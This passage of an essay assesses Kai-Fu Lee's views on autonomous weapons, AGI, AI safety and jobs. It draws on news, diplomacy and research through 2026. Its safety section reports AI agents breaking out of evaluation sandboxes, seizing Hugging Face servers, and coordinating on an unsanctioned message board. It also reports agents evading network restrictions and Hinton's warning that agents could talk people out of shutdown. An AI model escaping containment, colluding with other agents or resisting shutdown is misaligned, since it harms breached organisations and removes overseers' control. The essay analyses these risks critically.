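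Scharre thought a ban on autonomous weapons that target people had better prospects. Armies need a machine's speed less against a person on foot than against a missile. Civilians can also try to keep away from tanks and radars, but can do little about a weapon that targets people. Supporters of a full ban can reply that a narrow one would be easy to break, since a software update might turn a drone that targets vehicles into one that targets their drivers.

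The narrower ban fits most of Lee's argument, because his worst cases, assassination and genocide, both involve weapons that target people. It would prohibit the drones in *Slaughterbots* but allow the Harpy. It would do less to prevent escalation, because a machine that autonomously sinks a ship could start a war without targeting people. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit weapons that target people and also those whose effects humans cannot adequately predict or control, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

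### China's position

Lee's list of countries opposed to a ban on autonomous weapons left out Israel and France, which had also rejected one by 2018, as Kania (2018) noted in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It also left out China, which is more understandable because Chinese diplomats told a UN meeting on April 13, 2018 that they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. They stressed that the ban would cover only use, so countries could still develop and build the weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. China had also bought the Harpy, the weapon Lee chose as his example.

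The ban China favours would cover very little. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes to prohibit only weapons that have all five of these traits: they are lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of circumstances and targets, and learn new abilities beyond what people expected. Countries would regulate everything else by their own measures.

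The ban would not cover the drones in *Slaughterbots*, because they attack only selected people, or any weapon with a working off switch. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five traits anyway, and Kania thought that China's army, which prizes central control, was unlikely to deploy one. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako called the ban remarkably narrow and pointed out that it excludes many of the systems China is developing. Chinese delegates have disputed this, arguing that weapons with no human oversight at all may soon exist.

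Three months after Lee's essay, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, urged the great powers to show restraint in developing AI weapons, the South China Morning Post reported. But China says it will support a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe". Mako takes this to mean after countries agree on definitions. In November 2025, 156 states backed a UN resolution calling for progress towards an agreement. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained.

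### The Geneva talks

Most diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked them to start negotiating rules on these weapons by the end of 2026, and they met in Geneva from November 16 to decide whether to do so. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of supporters at 98.

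Løvold (2026), who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how delegates weakened the text. A clear majority had first backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and deleted the prohibitions.

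The nations at the UN talks now have until 2028 to develop measures that may not be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Lee had identified the main obstacles correctly. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was stalling on purpose while the Americans looked for a compromise. But the United States still resisted a binding treaty, and Britain preferred a non-binding agreement. China was among the countries that said they supported or were open to a new protocol. That position carries little risk for China as long as Russia blocks a protocol and China's own definition would exempt most weapons.

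Campaigners now want to negotiate elsewhere. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that countries can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. That may be true without a Russian veto, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons could refuse to sign.

### Iran and the strike on Minab

Activists quoted by ABC News say that drones able to attack on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet in widespread use. Armies use AI much more widely to help people choose targets. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran in February 2026, and reportedly wants to reach 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Guardian's reporting. If a hundred officers shared the work at that rate, each would have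 six minutes per target to check the intelligence. Lee expected armies to remove humans from these decisions to act faster, but armies can also speed up by leaving the humans who remain hardly any time to think.

One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the public does not know how much each factor contributed. Palantir, whose Maven system helped the Americans select targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision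 and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

If Amodei is right, a rule requiring a human decision would not have saved the school, because the Americans were already following one. Having a human involved also doesn't settle who is to blame, though Lee's contrast between soldiers and machines might suggest that it does. The fault could lie with whoever failed to update the intelligence, whoever ignored the warnings, the officer who approved the strike or the commanders who set the pace. Such mistakes also happen without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and blamed outdated maps. But AI lets an army act on bad information much faster. To assign responsibility for Minab, investigators will need to know what the system recommended and how long anyone had to check it.

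## 2023 to 2026: AGI and AI safety after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about a year after *AI 2041* came out, and Lee soon changed his mind about AGI. In 2023, the year he founded 01.AI, he told TIME that "by some measures, we've already achieved it" and that by others it was within grasp. Five years earlier he had thought it was decades away. He still worried mainly about misuse. He said an AI that can discover things people don't know might also help someone create weapons or manipulate the public with misinformation.

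In a February 2024 talk to business leaders in New York, Lee counted AI's existential threats among the "legitimate problems" but set them aside because his audience had come to hear about business (The Economic Club of New York, 2024). In 2017 he had said these threats were too far off to matter, but he did not repeat that claim in this talk. He went on to discuss mostly familiar dangers, such as lost jobs, manipulated elections and "bad people" who might use AI to invent a biological weapon.

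### Why the forecast failed

His interviewer in New York, Caroline Hyde, asked how the pace of AI could have surprised someone with his experience. Lee replied that *AI 2041* had described what generative AI would do, but that he "didn't think the particular algorithms would just work". He had found it inconceivable that a program could reach AGI by learning to predict the next word in the world's text. He recalled thinking that AI needed "five or six more huge breakthroughs", though the book had put the number at a dozen.

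Models now have most of the abilities that Lee listed as missing around 2020. A single model can use language and work across domains, answering questions about law, medicine and physics without retraining for each. It can also learn a new task from a few examples, but only after training on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Planning came later, with agents, which are AI systems that take a series of steps towards a goal. In 2024 Lee expected only small demonstrations of agents that year. By May 2026 he was telling executives that agents could plan and act for themselves and that AI would eventually write 99% of code, according to 环球网's *李开复给CEO划重点* (2026). Common sense is harder to judge because there is no agreed test for it, but today's models plainly have more of it than those of 2020. Whether any model is self-aware or feels love is still an open question, but nobody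 had to answer it for models to gain the other abilities.

Lee's clearest error was the premise that each missing ability would need its own discovery. Training models to predict the next word, with enough data and computing power, produced several of these abilities together. Researchers also added new ideas, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, but these took years rather than decades. Lee had also said there was no clear engineering route to AGI when OpenAI was already following one by making the same kind of network bigger.

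Lee's claim that superintelligence could not arise by accident has held up better, since OpenAI was trying to build general AI. But in *人民日报专访李开复*, an early 2025 People's Daily interview republished by 01.AI, he marvelled that models could solve very difficult mathematics and physics problems without being taught to. Developers therefore don't choose every ability their systems acquire.

### A lower bar for AGI

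In the same interview, Lee hoped for AGI "overall smarter than any human being" within ten years. That October, at a conference in Kazakhstan, he said he preferred to define AGI more practically, as AI that is better than 90% of people at 90% of tasks. Kazinform's *AI will surpass 90% of people in five years* (2025) reports that he expected this in about five years. By February 2026, he thought AI that could complete 90% of human tasks was two to three years away, according to *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (2026), a summary of a conversation on Chinese television.

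The dates moved closer partly because the standard became lower. To meet Lee's October definition, a system must outperform 90% of people at each of 90% of tasks. It may always do worse than the other 10% of people and be useless at the remaining tasks. A superintelligence would have to be far better than the best doctors, lawyers and engineers. Lee's standard is very low for specialised work. Probably fewer than one person in ten can write a working computer program, so a system that writes a poor one already outperforms 90% of people.

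The definition is useful for thinking about jobs, because an employer doesn't need a genius to replace an average worker, but it is less useful for thinking about danger. If the missing 10% of tasks are ones like folding laundry and fixing pipes, a system could fall short of AGI and still be excellent at hacking. A system could also meet the definition and still be easy to switch off.

### Pauses, races and open models

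In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. When Hyde raised the idea, Lee did not say whether he had signed the letter. He said he would favour a pause if someone could implement it and reliably detect violations, but he thought this impossible. Inspectors can look for nuclear material, but he believed determined researchers would always find enough chips to carry on.

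Lee's own career is evidence against part of this. He gave up building large models because the next ones would cost a billion dollars. A project of that size needs many advanced chips, which few companies make and which are hard to hide. Inspectors might therefore be able to police the largest training runs, even if they couldn't police smaller ones. Lee could reply that Chinese engineers keep finding ways to get similar results with far less computing power, so any limit on it would soon be out of date.

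He told People's Daily that governments should punish specific harmful acts and not slow the technology in general, because slowing it would reduce the country's competitiveness. This is compatible with what he said in New York, since no country would fall behind if all of them paused. But it is hard to reconcile with the prohibition on developing superintelligence demanded in a 2025 open letter.

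In Kazakhstan he was much harsher about the developers. Kazinform quotes him as saying that they "really do not pay attention" to building safe, controllable models and move too fast to test them properly. He thought this might cause a crisis large enough to make the whole industry more cautious. He also described darker possibilities in which people misuse superintelligent models, with bad actors getting hold of them or a government using them to control society as in Orwell's *1984*.

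Lee did not trust companies to regulate themselves, because he thought greed would lead them to rationalise their actions. In New York he proposed that governments apply existing laws, such as those against fraud, and hold companies to measurable safety promises. In Kazakhstan he also proposed lawsuits, and gave the example of credit cards, where companies prevent fraud because they have to pay for it.

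Liability works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a $5 million safety test would remove a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. A company that could pay for all the damage would face an expected loss of $10 million without the test, so the test is worth buying. But a start-up with only $100 million to lose would face an expected loss of $1 million, so it would save money by skipping the test. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest disasters, and no one could sue after human extinction.

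Lee described releasing 01.AI's models openly as his main contribution to safety as a developer. He told the New York audience that open models and public outreach were "the limit of what I can do in my position". He thought it very dangerous for one or two companies to control extremely intelligent systems, and argued that open models let many well-meaning people study them and help fight misuse, much as volunteers keep the Linux operating system secure. The comparison is weaker for deliberate misuse, because Linux users install security fixes to protect themselves, while a criminal who has downloaded a model that helps with making weapons has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

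01.AI's technical report on its Yi models (2024) describes more conventional precautions. The company filtered private data and violent or extremist material from the training text, and trained its chat models to resist requests for harmful content. These measures make casual misuse harder, but anyone with the weights can remove them through further training, and they do little to prevent loss of control. 01.AI now builds agents on other companies' models, so the safety of its products also depends on those companies' safety work.

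### Lee's reply to Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, warned in Shanghai in July 2025 that people could lose control of AI. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reports him saying that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them. He did not think people could rely on switching the agents off. By the time people tried, the agents would be like adults dealing with three-year-olds and could easily talk their users out of it, according to TMTPost's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Raises Alarm on AI Takeover Risks*.

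Lee replied in the television conversation of February 2026. He wrote afterwards, in *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026), that people should stop "lingering in fear" and treat safety as engineering. He wanted explainable systems, safety mechanisms independent of the AI, and sandboxes, where developers can test an AI without letting it affect anything outside.

This is a real advance on his position in 2017, because engineers have to start such work before the danger arrives. Aviation is a good precedent, since its engineers learned to expect failures and contain them. But an AI agent trying to finish a task may do something like searching for a way around its safeguards, which a faulty engine doesn't do.

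In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They took control of some of its servers and read sensitive internal information, according to 何涛 (2026), in *盖茨、奥尔特曼、马斯克，为何都在担忧这件事*. The independent evaluator METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

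The agents seem to have pursued a goal in a way their developers didn't want, which is the fault Lee had identified in objective functions in 2021. METR did not describe a struggle to survive of the kind Hinton predicted. Sandboxes are also harder to build for large numbers of agents than for ordinary software. If each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. If the agents can share what they find, one success may let all of them out.

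Explainability helped METR work out afterwards what the agents were probably trying to do. To prevent an attack, a person or another program has to understand the agents' plans in time to stop them.

Lee could answer that OpenAI had simply built a bad sandbox. In early 2026 he told Eleanor Olcott of the Financial Times that a bad outcome from AI would "almost certain[ly]" come from an American company, perhaps because somebody had accidentally left a door open. He blamed the race to AGI, in which each company expects the winner to crush the others. The break-in fits his prediction well. 何涛 also reports that Google's Gemini entered three real companies' systems during tests in May, and that Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents. But Lee conceded to Olcott that the Americans also have the more advanced models. A weaker model is less likely to escape from the same sandbox, so Chinese companies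 may have the same trouble as their models catch up, whatever they believe about the race.

More incidents followed. Dong (2026) notes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that on August 4 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents in controlled tests, which caused no known harm. 科技日报 reports in *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026) that around the end of September, OpenAI announced it had paused training its newest model after an agent evaded network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Lee had thought a pause impractical because nobody could enforce it on everyone, but a company can stop its own training without inspecting anyone else's.

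### Zeng Yi's case for slowing down

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, doubts that engineering of this sort will be enough. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he agrees with Lee that developers can handle nearer problems, such as privacy leaks and disinformation, through repeated cycles of attack, defence and evaluation. But he expects the usual way of giving AI human values to fail for superintelligence. That method trains a model to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly. Zeng does not explain why it would fail, but one likely reason is that people can't reliably rate work they don't understand.

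Zeng therefore wants to slow down until there is a solid foundation for safety, and says that countries with advanced AI must prevent the reckless development of superintelligence while there are no rules. According to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and driving them extinct had always existed. Lee's appeal to national competitiveness does not answer this concern, because a superintelligence that escaped human control would also endanger the country that built it.

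Zeng's own solution is less convincing. He hopes that superintelligence will develop empathy and altruism by itself instead of merely following outside rules. Nobody knows how to produce these traits, or how to tell a system that cares about people from one that has learned to appear caring. Zeng also assumes that superintelligence would be conscious, but it could cause the harm he fears without being conscious. People can at least test the outside constraints that Lee proposes.

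### The "right brain" and the person responsible

Lee now accepts that AI is smarter than people in many ways. At the launch of his 2026 book, he said it beats humans at "left brain" analysis but has no intuitive, creative "right brain", according to Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026). He said AI could never have made breakthroughs such as the iPhone, reusable rockets and ChatGPT by itself. He had earlier told People's Daily that AI cannot create entirely new concepts because it learns from data.

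AI's mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against that reason. On November 24, OpenAI released AI solutions to two optimization problems. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. One solution is a new kind of efficient algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best plan under limits such as a budget. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about how many edges can separate two corners of a many-dimensional solid. Nobody had found these solutions before, so they weren't in any training data.

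Lee can still make the narrower claim that these problems belong to what he calls closed domains, because mathematicians had already posed them and a computer can check a proof, whereas no one had asked Apple for an iPhone. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, made a related point in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems but said the real goal was understanding. Still, Lee's examples can't show what AI can't do, since today's models did not exist when Apple designed the iPhone. A fairer test would be to ask today's models for new products and theories and see whether any prove valuable.

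The other limit Lee sees is that AI cannot take responsibility. According to IT之家's *李开复：AI 没有办法承担责任* (2026), he said in September that AI can help a manager identify risks and weigh evidence, but a person must make the final judgement and answer for it. In December he called this AI's "fatal flaw", asking what anyone could do to punish it besides unplugging the machine or removing the software. He assumed that people could unplug it, which Hinton doubts.

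Under the law so far, as in Lee's view, someone other than the AI must answer for what it does. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI*. But holding a person responsible for an AI doesn't give that person control over it. Lee imagines a company adding 10,000 AI workers. If one manager had to approve one decision a day from each, the manager would have less than three seconds per decision in an eight-hour day. Like officers who approve targets in war, the manager could be blamed for decisions that nobody had time to examine.

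### Jobs after the revision

On December 2, 2026, Lee revised his best-known forecast, that AI could displace 40% of jobs within 15 years. "Forty percent would be a very conservative estimate," he said, because language models and agents had advanced faster than he had predicted (Ganglani, 2026, *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*). He gave no new figure. He now considers analysis, brainstorming and strategy to be among the work most at risk, although in 2018 he had told workers that creativity and strategy made a job safer.

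He was more optimistic in early 2025, when he told readers of People's Daily that cars, computers and phones had destroyed jobs without leaving people short of work. He said tens of millions of jobs already existed in labelling data for AI, and bet that within five years AI would create ten times as many new ones. He did not explain how this fitted with his older view that AI would eliminate jobs without replacing them.

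Lee had expected significant job losses to show in the data as early as 2024. Two years later the evidence is still mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement…* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France's *Generative AI* reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

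If AI is the cause, these findings suggest that it is affecting young people first. They don't refute Lee's forecast, which was about jobs that could be displaced. Forecasts of actual displacement are milder. Ganglani cites a McKinsey estimate that the American economy will lose about 36 million jobs by 2035 and create 41 million, though only about one in seven displaced workers will have a smooth path to a new job.

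Lee still wants governments to tax the wealth that AI creates and give the money to people who lose their jobs. He said in December that this could work for most countries, but that poor ones would probably lack "the AI tycoons to tax". He was less hopeful in 2017, when he predicted that nearly every country except the United States and China would have too few AI profits to tax.
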